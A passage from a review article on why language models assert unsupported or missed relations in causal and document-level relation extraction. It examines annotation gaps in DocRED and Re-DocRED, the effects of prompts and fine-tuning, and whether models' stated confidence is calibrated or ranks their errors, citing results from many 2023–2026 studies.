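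It is unclear why examples have this effect. The model wasn't simply copying the labels, since it moved towards "yes" even when given twice as many "no" examples as "yes" examples. In another test, Gao and colleagues gave the model the four solved examples most similar to each new pair. When all four were non-causal, it still accepted 78% of the non-causal pairs as causal. Gao and colleagues suggest that examples bring out the model's strongest ability, which is recognising causes. The effect also varied between models. With four causal and two non-causal examples, text-davinci-002 accepted fewer non-causal pairs than it did with no examples.

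Gao and colleagues wrote three prompts that asked gpt-3.5-turbo to list every causal pair in a sentence instead of answering yes or no. Recall fell from 80% to between 8% and 16%, and precision from 28% to between 5% and 14%. With one prompt, the model listed only about three-quarters as many pairs as the gold annotation contains. But the model also had to find the events, and Gao and colleagues attribute the poor scores to that extra step.

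### Counts for later models

More recent models still accept too many pairs on these benchmarks. Zhao and Yan measure this with a causal hallucination rate, defined as accuracy on causal pairs minus accuracy on non-causal pairs. A model that always answers yes scores 100, one that always answers no scores −100, and one that guesses at random scores about 0. Despite its name, the rate therefore measures a model's bias toward yes or no rather than how often it is wrong. It is positive exactly when the signal-detection criterion c is negative.

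On EventStoryLine, Llama3.1-8B had a rate of 61 and Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3-30B had 60. Together with their average accuracies, these rates imply that both models labeled about 89% of the causal pairs and 71% of the non-causal pairs as causal. Zhao and Yan give GPT-4 a rate of 53, which is the gap in Gao and colleagues' 2023 results. The smallest Qwen model Zhao and Yan tested, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a rate of 84. Worked examples in the prompt reduced this to 70, and fine-tuning reduced it to 6.

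*Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation* (Zeng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found less extreme over-prediction. With a simple prompt, DeepSeek-V3 had a precision of 20.5% and a recall of 69.8% on Causal-TimeBank. GPT-4o-mini had 15.4% and 77.8%, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, had 28.2% and 76.0%. Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of predicted to annotated relations, though only roughly here because the figures are averages over repeated samples. The ratio is around three for the DeepSeek models and five for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 16 for GPT-4.

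Some of that improvement may come from the procedure. Zeng and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and counted a relation only when the two answers agreed, which removes many spurious yes answers. Worked examples had mixed effects in their tests, raising DeepSeek-V3's precision on Causal-TimeBank to 25.3% but lowering Qwen2.5-32B's on EventStoryLine from 34.0% to 27.1%. The newest models in any of these studies date from 2025, so how often the leading models of late 2026 over-predict is still unknown.

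### Models that assert too few relations

Low precision does not always come with over-prediction. *DOREMI* (Menotti, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia documents with 96 types of relation. The prompt contained a document, a numbered list of its entities and the permitted relations. The model had to give the relations between every pair of entities, using the code "999" for pairs that had none.

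GPT-4.1 returned 3,422 triples, about a quarter as many as the 12,275 in the gold annotation, yet its precision was only 19.9%. Its recall was 5.3%. The best small model in the same comparison, trained on DocRED-style data, had a precision of 59% and a recall of 65%.

Menotti and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 left out far more relations than it added, so a general tendency to assert relations can't explain its low precision. Their counts therefore don't support one of the explanations they give for the poor results, that language models often overestimate positive relations because they struggle with the large number of unrelated pairs.

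The size of the request may explain the omissions. A document with 20 entities has 380 ordered pairs, and a complete reply would consist mostly of entries marked "999". GPT-4.1 may have listed only the relations that stood out, much as Mraz and colleagues' models did when they had to produce all their triples at once. For precision, a triple counts as correct only if its head, tail and relation type all match the gold. If GPT-4.1 chose the wrong type for two related entities, it made a false assertion and also missed a gold relation. Some of the rejected triples may be relations that DocRED's annotators overlooked, but precision was even lower, at 16%, on documents from the same collection that other researchers had re-annotated more completely.

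Llama-3.3-70B scored even lower on the same test, with 2.4% precision and 0.25% recall. These scores are hard to interpret because Menotti and colleagues used a compressed version of the model and limited each reply to 1,000 tokens, or word pieces. That limit could have cut many lists short.

Models can also miss relations when asked about one pair at a time. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs via Potential Outcomes Framework and Actual Causality*, drew equal numbers of causal and non-causal pairs from EventStoryLine, including pairs whose events are in different sentences. They compared texts of different lengths while holding the number of events and the distance between them roughly constant. The table gives accuracy on causal pairs minus accuracy on non-causal pairs, in percentage points, so a negative number means the model leans towards answering no.

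| Model | Under 300 words | 300–600 words | 600–1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +4 | +20 | +47 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −42 | −6 | +9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −8 | +8 | +29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −49 | −23 | −12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | +36 | +42 | +45 |

All five models became more biased towards yes as the texts grew longer, and two of them switched from under-predicting relations to over-predicting them. Most of the models became more biased towards no as the number of events in a text increased. Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from −1 on texts with fewer than 20 events to −61 on texts with 40 to 60. Prompting the models to reason step by step also shifted them towards no. On short texts, it moved GPT-3.5-turbo's score from +4 to −47.

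*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that Qwen models often decline to infer a causal relation, citing too little information, even when the text contains enough. The survey calls this tendency to answer no "causal neglect". It is the reverse of failing to detect missing evidence. The survey suggests that it may come from post-training, when developers teach a model how to respond after it has learned from large amounts of text.

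The last two rows of the table support that suggestion. Both models began as Qwen2.5-14B, but one had further training on answers written by DeepSeek-R1. On texts under 300 words, the original accepted 40% of the causal pairs and 11% of the non-causal ones, while the retrained version accepted 76% and 60%. Since both models share the same original training text, reporting bias in that text can't explain why one tends to reject pairs and the other tends to accept them. The retrained version was also worse at telling causal pairs from non-causal ones, with a d′ of about 0.5 against 1.0, so a lower threshold for accepting pairs doesn't fully explain its extra assertions. We can't tell from the accuracies whether the further training also raised the model's confidence.

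## How much of the lost precision comes from the annotation

All the precision scores so far depend on an answer key, so a correct relation in the model's output counts as an error if the key lacks it. Often the annotators missed the relation, and sometimes their guidelines excluded it, as with the storm's indirect effect on the bridge in the Marden example.

The list of permitted relation types may also have no name for a relation that the text supports. Wesslund, Stenström and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports*, give the example of a sentence in which investing activities largely drove a company's net cash. The triple (net cash, driven by, investing activities) is faithful to the sentence, but it counts as a hallucination because the permitted relations in the example are "reports metric" and "has value".

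Even when the list has a suitable label, a model may choose a similar one instead. *Relation as a Prior* (Pi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answered "country" where the annotated label was "country of citizenship". Such a mismatch lowers both precision and recall.

DocRED, the collection of Wikipedia documents on which GPT-4.1 scored badly, is the best dataset for measuring these losses because two teams have since relabelled parts of it.

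### How DocRED came to miss most of its relations

An average DocRED document has about 200 words and 19.5 entities, which form nearly 400 ordered pairs. With 96 relation types, that makes about 38,000 possible triples per document, too many to check by hand. When DocRED was built in 2019, programs therefore suggested candidates. About 20 per document came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and about eight from an extraction model. Annotators then removed the wrong suggestions and were supposed to add any missing triples. The result was about 12.5 triples per document.

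In *Does Recommend-Revise Produce Reliable Annotations?*, Huang, Hao and colleagues (2022) examined 96 DocRED documents and found that the annotators had kept 1,167 suggested relations and added only 47. Huang and colleagues then had two experts label the same documents from scratch, checking every pair of entities, which took about half an hour per document. The total rose from 1,214 relations to 3,308, so the original annotation lacked nearly two-thirds of them. It was more likely to include relations whose types and entities are common in Wikidata than those involving obscure ones.

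*Revisiting DocRED* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a larger revision of the dataset, called Re-DocRED. The team, a different one from the team behind the event graphs, trained three extraction models on DocRED and collected their suggestions for 4,053 documents. Two people checked each suggestion against the text, and a third settled disagreements. One document is about the Taylor Swift song "I Knew You Were Trouble", which Max Martin and Shellback produced. DocRED lists only Martin as a producer, while Re-DocRED lists both.

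In the test set, Re-DocRED raised the average from 12.3 triples per document to 34.6. Huang and colleagues' experts had found 34.5 per document by a quite different method, which suggests that neither revision has very large gaps. Re-DocRED probably still lacks relations that none of its three models predicted. It may also contain some incorrect ones, because the team accepted DocRED's original triples without rechecking them.

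Gaps of this size can make a perfect extractor appear to assert too many relations. In the 998 documents used in the next comparison, DocRED has 12,275 triples and Re-DocRED has 34,631, with about 11,900 in common. A program that returned exactly the Re-DocRED triples would return 2.8 times as many triples as DocRED contains. Scored against DocRED, it would have a recall of 0.97 but a precision of only 0.34.

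If an answer key contains a random share k of the true relations, the effect on precision is simple:

measured precision ≈ k × true precision

An experiment by Tan, Xu and colleagues fits this formula. They changed 30% of the relation labels to "no relation" in Re-TACRED, a carefully relabelled collection of single sentences. The precision of a trained classifier fell from 90.6% to 65.6%, close to the 63.4% that the formula gives for k = 0.7. They changed labels in the training data as well as the test data, which probably explains why recall also fell, from 91.3% to 71.7%.

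### The same output scored against both keys

Sun had GPT-5.2 extract relations from the 998 documents and scored the identical output against DocRED and then Re-DocRED. Any change in the scores must therefore come from the annotation. (Re-DocRED also corrects how some names are grouped into entities, so a little of the change may come from that.)

With a plain prompt, GPT-5.2's F1 was 0.298 against DocRED and 0.286 against Re-DocRED, which has the fuller key. If missing annotation were the main reason for low scores, the fuller key should have raised them. Sun doesn't list precision and recall for this run, but an appendix gives the counts for another first attempt by GPT-5.2 with nearly the same F1.

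| GPT-5.2, first attempt, 998 documents | DocRED | Re-DocRED |
|---|---|---|
| Triples in the gold | 12,275 | 34,631 |
| Triples asserted | 15,825 | 15,825 |
| Matches | 4,241 | 7,302 |
| Precision | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Recall | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| F1 | 0.302 | 0.289 |
| Over-prediction ratio | 1.29 | 0.46 |

The F1 score equals twice the number of matches divided by the sum of asserted and gold triples. Under the fuller key, matches rose by 72% but that sum rose by 80%, so F1 fell slightly. GPT-5.2 had found 35% of the relations in the original key but only about 14% of the net additions.

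Precision rose from 0.27 with the original DocRED key to 0.46 with the fuller Re-DocRED key. The number of apparent errors fell from 11,584 to 8,523, so gaps in DocRED accounted for about a quarter of the lost precision. Of every 100 triples GPT-5.2 asserted, about 27 matched the original key, and the fuller key added 19 more. Another eight were unusable, for instance because they named an entity that the scoring program couldn't find in the document. The other 46 were usable but still had no match. Some of these are probably correct relations that have a slightly different label or that Re-DocRED also lacks. Sun's study included no human evaluation, so the number of correct ones is unknown.

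Annotation gaps explain much more of the lost precision for small models trained on DocRED than for GPT-5.2. When Huang and colleagues scored a classifier called ATLOP against their experts' answer key, its precision rose from 66.3% to 90.3%, so about 70% of its apparent errors were correct relations. Precision for BiLSTM, the weakest model they tested, rose from 50.2% to 66.6%, so only a third of its apparent errors were correct. GPT-5.2's share is closer to BiLSTM's. ATLOP could learn how DocRED's annotators used each label from thousands of training documents, whereas GPT-5.2 saw only a handful of examples in its prompt.

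Other results also suggest that better annotation raises language models' scores very little. Pi and colleagues list an F1 of 21.9 for ChatGPT on DocRED and 20.6 on Re-DocRED, while ATLOP, retrained on the fuller labels, rose from 61.1 to 77.6. In Menotti and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 was less precise on re-annotated documents, so the improvement that Sun found may not be typical.

Whether GPT-5.2 appears to over-predict also depends on the annotation. Against DocRED, it seemed to assert 29% more relations than it should have. Against Re-DocRED, it asserted fewer than half as many as the documents support, and more than half of its assertions were still wrong. A low threshold for asserting relations would produce too many assertions, so it doesn't explain this result well, although GPT-5.2, like GPT-4.1, may have cut its lists short. Sun didn't measure confidence, so overconfidence remains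 possible.

GPT-5.2 did much better on DWIE, a collection with nearly exhaustive annotation. Its first attempt on 200 documents had a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.62. DWIE also has different relation types, and the prompt contained more detailed examples, so better annotation is only one possible reason for the higher scores. Because the same model's precision can be about a quarter on one benchmark and three-quarters on another, it is risky to infer a general trait such as overconfidence from precision on a single collection.

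### How gaps in the key distort attempts at repair

Sun also devised a way to detect an incomplete key without relabelling it. Some relations imply others. A spouse triple implies its reverse, and if a is the father of b, then b is the child of a. Sun took ten such rules from Wikidata's own definitions and had a program apply them to the gold annotation:

closure defect = implied triples missing from the gold / triples in the gold

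DocRED has 82 spouse triples in the 998 documents, and for six of them the reverse triple is missing. Across all ten rules, the closure defect is 1.71% for DocRED (about 210 missing triples) and 0.257% for Re-DocRED (about 89).

The measure is useful as a warning but greatly understates how much is missing. It gives a defect of 1.71%, but Re-DocRED added 22,754 triples to the same documents, almost twice as many as they originally had. Only 6.8% of the added triples follow from the rules. For example, no rule could have recovered Shellback's credit as a producer.

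An incomplete answer key can also make a harmful repair look helpful. Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and then revises its own answer, had the best F1 of eight methods under DocRED, at 0.329. The same output scored 0.272 against Re-DocRED, which put it fifth, below the plain prompt. The method that ranked first under Re-DocRED gives the model a list of the rules its output breaks. It had ranked fifth under DocRED, and its F1 barely changed, from 0.294 to 0.296. Its lead over the plain prompt was too small to be statistically reliable after Sun corrected for the number of comparisons.

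Self-Refine lost its lead because it works mainly by deletion. GPT-5.2 deleted about 7,000 triples when it revised its answers. Under DocRED's annotation, 14% of these were true relations, so deleting them seemed worthwhile, but under Re-DocRED's annotation, 31% were true. Nearly half of the F1 gain under DocRED came from GPT-5.2 writing entity names more accurately the second time, which reduced the number of unusable entries, rather than from reading the text better.

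Self-Refine looks better on precision alone, which rose from 0.27 to 0.36 under DocRED and from 0.46 to 0.59 under Re-DocRED. Of the deleted triples, 31% were true, compared with 46% of all triples in the first attempt, so GPT-5.2 had some ability to pick out its weaker assertions. But recall, which was already lower than precision, fell from 0.21 to 0.18 under Re-DocRED.

Training against an incomplete key causes a similar problem. Sun fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on DocRED and then used reinforcement learning with a reward based mostly on F1 against DocRED's annotation. This raised F1 by 0.025 under DocRED, but under Re-DocRED F1 changed by −0.005, which is within chance. The model had cut its assertions by 18%, and about 20% of those it dropped were true relations, so it had partly learned to omit what DocRED's annotators omitted. On DWIE, where annotators had left out much less,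 the same kind of training raised both precision and recall and cut assertions by only 1.7%. Sun copied the DocRED figures from logs because a hardware failure destroyed the original records of those training runs.

### Reading the triples against the text

Rescoring can only replace one answer key with another. The alternative is to check each triple against the source text. Ilves, Barbu and Übi (2026), in *Large Language Models for Knowledge Graph Extraction*, had three evaluators compare Gemini 3 Pro's output with the text and gold annotation of ten DocRED documents. Gemini produced 156 triples, compared with 149 in the gold annotation, so there was almost no over-prediction, but only 60 triples matched.

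The evaluators judged many of the other 96 to be valid. For one document, about a journalist and author, the gold annotation had two triples, and Gemini found 15 more that the text supported, including books, awards and publishers. Other triples had a defensible label that differed from the gold label, such as "parent organization" instead of "part of". Ilves and colleagues describe the valid extras as a "substantial portion" but don't count them, so we can't tell from their study how much of the lost precision these extras explain.

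The quality of the gold annotation can't explain differences between models scored on the same documents. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model than Gemini, asserted about 275 triples in the same test, nearly twice as many as the gold annotation contains. Only nine matched, for a precision of 3%, compared with 38% for Gemini.

The evaluators also found that some gold triples recorded facts from Wikidata that the document didn't contain, such as a person's nationality. If a model supplies the nationality from what it learned in training, the scoring counts it as correct. A model that extracts only what the document states loses recall. Precision on DocRED can therefore overstate as well as understate how well the text supports a model's output.

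Differences in wording are easier to rule out as the main cause. Yamamoto, Kabal and colleagues, in *Exploring LLM To Extract Knowledge Graph From Academic Abstracts*, matched triples to a gold annotation by hand and accepted any that meant the same thing. Precision still ranged from 0.14 to 0.82 across four systems and three computer science abstracts. On one abstract, two systems that both used Gemini 2.5 Flash had precisions of 0.60 and 0.15, so the extraction procedure made a large difference even with the same model and annotation. With only three abstracts, a few triples can change these figures substantially, and matching by meaning still counts a correct triple as an error if the annotators missed the relation.

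Checks that don't use a gold annotation give far lower error rates. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a research agent that searches the web and stores what it finds as a knowledge graph. They examined all 6,014 triples from the first round of 100 research tasks and found 2.4% of them faulty. In 1.48% of the triples, the relation was connected to the evidence but not directly stated there. Another 0.65%, or about 39 triples, had no grounding in the evidence, and 0.27% distorted the relation's meaning or direction. In one triple, for instance, media misrepresentation worsened legal barriers, whereas in the evidence the misrepresentation resulted from the barriers. Some of the 1.48% may be reasonable inferences, so the rate of unsupported relations is between 0.65% and 2.1%.

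Shi and colleagues write only that "we analyzed" the triples, without specifying whether people or a model checked them, how many checkers there were, or how often they agreed. The evidence was easier to read than a typical document, because a language model had reduced each web page to selected passages and a short summary.

Wesslund and colleagues relied mostly on machine checks. They extracted triples from the annual reports of two companies, Volvo and Elekta, and had a program look for each subject and object in the source passage. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the Volvo report, exact matching failed for 65.2% of subjects. This overstated the rate of hallucination, because Gemini had often replaced a pronoun with the name it stood for or supplied a subject that the sentence left implicit. When a language model rechecked the failures, the rate fell to 1.6% for subjects, and from 22.5% to 0.24%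 for objects.

The researchers reviewed ten of the checking model's decisions by hand and agreed with all ten, but a sample that small is still compatible with an error rate of about one in four. Model judges can also make elementary mistakes. *Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction* (2025) gives an example with two drugs that have six side effects each, which makes 12 relations. GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, counted six. It also counted five as correct when eight were.

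A more serious limitation is that Wesslund and colleagues checked only the entities. In the Marden example, the false triple (power cut, caused, bridge closure) would pass, because the news item mentions both events. The 1.6% therefore doesn't measure how often a model connects real entities with a relation that the text doesn't support, which is the error at issue here.

Shi and colleagues' figure does concern relations, but it is compatible with very low precision against a gold annotation because it reflects a less demanding test. Their checkers only had to decide whether the evidence supported a triple. For a triple to count as correct on DocRED, the annotators must also have recorded it with the same label, out of 96. Even if the text supported 97.6% of an extractor's triples, the extractor's precision would be only about 0.33 against a gold annotation that contained a random third of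 the supported relations.

The tasks also differ, because Shi and colleagues' agent could avoid doubtful cases by choosing which relations to record and describing them in its own words. Llama3 had to answer questions about every pair of events, and human judges rejected about 30% of the edges in even its best event graphs. An error rate of 2.4% is plausible for a model that picks its own relations from short, relevant notes, but it doesn't show that most of the 46 unmatched triples in every 100 from GPT-5.2 are correct.

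## What models' stated confidence shows

Researchers test for overconfidence directly by asking a model for a confidence score with each answer and comparing the scores with how often the answers are right. On extraction tasks, models are usually overconfident, sometimes by more than 70 points. Whether this lowers their precision depends on whether their wrong relations get lower scores than their correct ones.

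### Expected calibration error and ranking

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts the N answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by the number of answers in it, n_b:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model returns 20 relations at three levels of confidence.

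| Confidence | Relations | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.25. Average confidence is 0.72 and accuracy is 0.55, a difference of only 0.17, because the model is underconfident in the bottom row. ECE equals this difference when a model is overconfident in every bin.

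A model could also state a confidence of 0.55 for all 20 relations. Its ECE would then be zero, but the scores couldn't be used to tell which relations were wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out this limitation. Researchers therefore measure ranking separately, usually with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model in the table has an AUROC of 0.55.

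### What correcting the confidence changes

Suppose two models each return ten relations, of which three are correct. Model A outputs a confidence of 0.9 for every relation. Model B outputs 0.95 for four of its relations, including the three correct ones, and 0.85 for the other six. A researcher then replaces each confidence score with the share of that model's relations at that score that are correct.

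| Model | Relations | Correct | Stated confidence | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B, upper group | 4 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| B, lower group | 6 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 |

The correction reduces model A's ECE from 0.6 to zero, but the graph still contains the same ten relations, so precision stays at 0.3. Only a cut-off can remove relations, but here a cut-off of 0.3 or lower keeps all ten and a higher one removes all ten.

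Model B is about as overconfident, with an ECE of 0.59, but a cut-off of 0.9 on its original scores keeps four relations, at a precision of 0.75. After the correction, a cut-off of 0.5 keeps the same four. The gain in precision comes from how model B ranks the relations, and the correction only changes where the cut-off should be.

Overconfidence does lower precision if the cut-off is fixed in advance. With a rule that keeps everything above 0.5, all of model B's relations pass before the correction and only four pass after it. The overconfidence explanation therefore needs two things to be true. Wrong relations must get lower confidence than correct ones, and the model, or a program that filters its output, must apply a cut-off that the inflated scores exceed. (The cut-off that gives the best F1 is a further question.)

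### ChatGPT's confidence in 2023

Li, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Information Extraction Capabilities*, made the first such measurement for relation extraction. They gave ChatGPT seven kinds of extraction task and asked for a confidence score from 1 to 100 with each prediction. They compared it with BERT models trained on each task, whose confidence is a computed probability. The tasks included relation classification, where the model only has to label the relation between two marked entities, and relation extraction, where it also has to find the entities.

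| Task and dataset | ECE, ChatGPT | ECE, BERT | ChatGPT's mean confidence, right / wrong | BERT's mean confidence, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity typing, BBN | 0.026 | 0.012 | 0.888 / 0.828 | 0.971 / 0.904 |
| Relation classification, SemEval2010 | 0.460 | 0.023 | 0.868 / 0.839 | 0.983 / 0.871 |
| Relation extraction, ACE05 | 0.745 | 0.020 | 0.760 / 0.764 | 0.995 / 0.883 |

ChatGPT's ECE of 0.745 on ACE05 is mainly due to nearly all of its relations being wrong. Its average confidence was 0.76, which implies an accuracy of about 2% if it was overconfident in every bin. Its F1 for relations on this dataset was 4.5%, compared with 63.7% for BERT. ChatGPT was overconfident in the strict sense that its confidence exceeded its accuracy, but its confidence was not unusually high. BERT was more confident than ChatGPT, even when BERT was wrong.

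The comparison with BERT may also be unfair. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, so BERT's ECE could be 0.020 only if BERT was right at least 97% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with its F1. BERT's ECE may include the many pairs it correctly left unrelated, which would be easy cases.

For precision, it matters more that ChatGPT was no more confident when it was right on ACE05 (0.760) than when it was wrong (0.764). It behaved much like model A, so lowering its confidence would probably not have helped identify the false relations. On SemEval2010, ChatGPT was three points more confident when it was right.

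More accurate models since then have not always been better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

### How much of the overconfidence is disagreement with the key

A model can look overconfident because good answers are marked wrong when they don't match the answer key. Li and colleagues tested this by letting ChatGPT describe relations in its own words and having three experts vote on whether each answer was reasonable. On about 200 examples from SemEval2010, the experts accepted 84.3% of the free-form labels. When ChatGPT had to choose from a fixed list of labels, only 43.3% of its choices matched the key.

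ChatGPT's average confidence on SemEval2010 was about 85%, but its first choice matched the annotated label only 42.5% of the time, so it was overconfident by about 42 points. The annotated label was among its top five choices 76% of the time, so much of the difficulty may have been in choosing between similar labels. If ChatGPT was equally confident in its free-form answers, its average confidence almost exactly matched the share of those answers that experts judged correct.

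This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experts judged different answers from those marked wrong against the key. They could also use background knowledge, so they might have accepted a relation that was true but absent from the sentence. On ACE05, where ChatGPT had to find the entities too, the experts accepted only 23.9% of its free-form answers, while 14.9% of its answers using fixed labels matched the key. A confidence of 76% is still about 50 points higher than the experts' acceptance rate. Disagreement with the key could explain nearly all the overconfidence on SemEval2010 but only a small part of it on ACE05.

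*From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) gives a more detailed breakdown for newer models. It follows up *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025), which found three models inconsistent and overconfident on reports of computer intrusions. Qian had DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash read 315 such reports and list the hacking groups, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques involved in each incident, so the confidence scores apply to entities rather than relations.

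Precision on the test reports ranged from 0.06 to 0.34 and recall from 0.81 to 0.98. The models' average confidence was between 80% and just over 90%, and their expected calibration error (ECE) across all the reports ranged from 0.53 to 0.94. A more expensive model, GPT-6.1-Sol, did no better, with an ECE of 0.63 to 0.94. The gold annotation lists only the main entities in each incident. GLM-5.3-Flash returned an average of 15 vulnerabilities per report, where the gold annotation had at most two.

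To find out what the surplus consisted of, Qian had two other language models label a sample of 360 extracted items and a third settle their disagreements. When the sample was weighted to represent all the output, 65.6% of items were background mentions, which the report named in connection with something other than the incident. Another 19.9% belonged to the incident but were missing from the gold standard, and only 1.2% had no basis in the report. These are percentages of all extracted items, including the 12.7% that matched the gold standard, so the shares among errors alone are somewhat higher.

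A model that lists a vulnerability as part of an incident is asserting a relation between the two. If the report mentions the vulnerability only as background, that relation is unsupported, even though the name is real and appears in the text. By this definition, unsupported relations were the most common kind of error. Qian's conclusion that hallucination is not the main problem is true if hallucination means only invented names.

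Even with a better answer key, stated confidence of 80% to 90% would be at least 50 points too high. In the same breakdown, only about 30% of the extracted items belonged to the incident, whether or not the gold annotations listed them. This estimate relies on labels from language models that no human checked.

Qian added a sentence to each of 45 reports, naming a fake vulnerability and explicitly marking it as unrelated to the case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still linked the fake vulnerability to the incident 26.7% of the time, and GLM-5.3-Flash did so 4.5% of the time. The average stated confidence in these links was 98%. The models misread the evidence and were far too sure of the result. Gaps in the annotation cannot explain these errors, because the correct answer was known for every added item.

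### Whether wrong relations get lower scores

Overconfident scores can still be useful if they rank relations well. *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for relations. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.5-27B extracted triples from 500 documents in Re-DocRED, the fuller revision of DocRED, and stated a confidence for each triple. Precision ranged from 0.27 to 0.53, counting only triples whose head and tail matched annotated entities. It was this low even though no model returned more than 60% as many triples as the gold annotations contain.

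Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.79 for GPT-4.1 and 0.75 for Qwen3.5-27B. The probability that each model gave to the words of the triple had a lower AUROC, 0.63 for both models. Both were much better than the ChatGPT of 2023 at giving lower scores to wrong relations, though the documents and prompts also differed.

Lin and colleagues simulated a reviewer who had time to check only part of the graph and started with the triples the model was least confident in. They counted the errors among the checked triples, and these counts also show how precision would change if a program deleted them all instead.

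| Least confident triples deleted | Precision, Qwen3.5-27B | Correct triples lost | Precision, GPT-4.1 | Correct triples lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0% | 0.31 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.49 | 6% | 0.37 | 4% |
| 30% | 0.54 | 11% | 0.40 | 8% |

The scores are clearly informative, since deleting triples at random would leave precision unchanged and lose 20% or 30% of the correct ones. But even after a program deletes three triples in ten, nearly half of Qwen3.5-27B's remaining triples and 60% of GPT-4.1's are wrong. F1 stays at about 0.28 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.20 for GPT-4.1 because recall was already low.

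Some of the remaining errors come from the answer key. Two other language models judged that the text supported 20.5% of the Qwen3.5-27B triples marked wrong and 15.8% of the GPT-4.1 ones. Counting those as correct would raise overall precision to 0.54 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.42 for GPT-4.1. Lin and colleagues tested how well the confidence scores ranked triples, not how well calibrated they were, so their results don't show how overconfident the models were.

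In the same study, better ranking didn't always lead to a better graph. A classifier trained on 86 features, including stated confidence and word probabilities, raised the AUROC to 0.87 for both models. When the reviewer used it to choose 869 of Qwen3.5-27B's triples to check, 859 were wrong, so even a perfect ranking could have found only ten more errors. Better ranking matters more when the reviewer has time to check more of the graph.

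Ranking by stated confidence was less reliable in the intrusion reports. Qian compared the precision of the 30% of items with the highest stated confidence with the precision of all items. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gain was only 4 to 7 percentage points, depending on the kind of entity. More than 97% of the stated scores were 80 or above, which left little room to distinguish between items. Running the extraction five times and ranking items by how often they appeared gave gains of 12 to 18 points. For GLM-5.3-Flash, ranking by stated confidence raised precision on hacking groups by 32 points.

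Errors can even get higher confidence scores than correct answers. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 open models whether one variable directly causes another, for every pair of variables in six published causal graphs. The models saw variable names and sometimes definitions, but no text to extract from, so the test concerns their parametric knowledge. They accepted as direct 40% of the pairs in which the first variable affects the second only indirectly, and stated at least 80% confidence in about four-fifths of those errors.

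Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.36 for the smaller models and 0.45 for the larger ones, both worse than chance. Most pairs are unrelated, so most correct answers were "no", and the AUROC could fall below 0.5 if the models stated less confidence in "no" than in "yes". That would be consistent with a bias towards asserting relations, but it would not by itself show which false relations to remove.

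Some errors may be impossible for a model to detect from its input, such as when it accurately copies a badly scanned number. In *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), leading models got 26% of the fields wrong when extracting data from invoices. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69 and word probabilities had 0.71. The paper attributes many of the errors to unreadable pages and faulty text scanning.

### Better calibration with the same relations

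In *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) corrected the confidence of a small extraction model, CALON, without improving its ranking. They built CALON from a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. For each ordered pair of entities, it computes a probability for every relation type and for "no relation", rather than writing out its confidence. It returns a relation if the combined probability of the relation types exceeds a cut-off.

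Almost all pairs are unrelated, so the researchers gave those pairs only a tenth of the normal weight in training to stop them from dominating. As a side effect, CALON's odds for "no relation" came out ten times too low, which made it overconfident in its relations. The correction multiplies those odds by ten. If p is the original probability that some relation holds, the corrected probability is:

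corrected p = p / (p + 10 × (1 − p))

The correction lowers an original probability of 0.90 to 0.47, and it lowers the original cut-off of 0.85 to 0.36. A program that corrects both the probabilities and the cut-off returns the same relations as before. If the cut-off stayed at 0.85, the program would return far fewer, because a relation would then need an original probability of about 0.98 to pass.

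Wang, Xiao and colleagues refitted the cut-off on separate data. Across 18 relation benchmarks, the correction reduced average ECE from 0.25 to 0.11, while average F1 went from 49.8% to 49.9%. A further adjustment that rescaled all the probabilities brought ECE to about 0.10 and F1 to 49.7%. On LitBank, which tests linking mentions of the same character or thing in novels, CALON's ECE fell from 0.40 to 0.04, but its F1 rose only from 16.8% to 17.3%.

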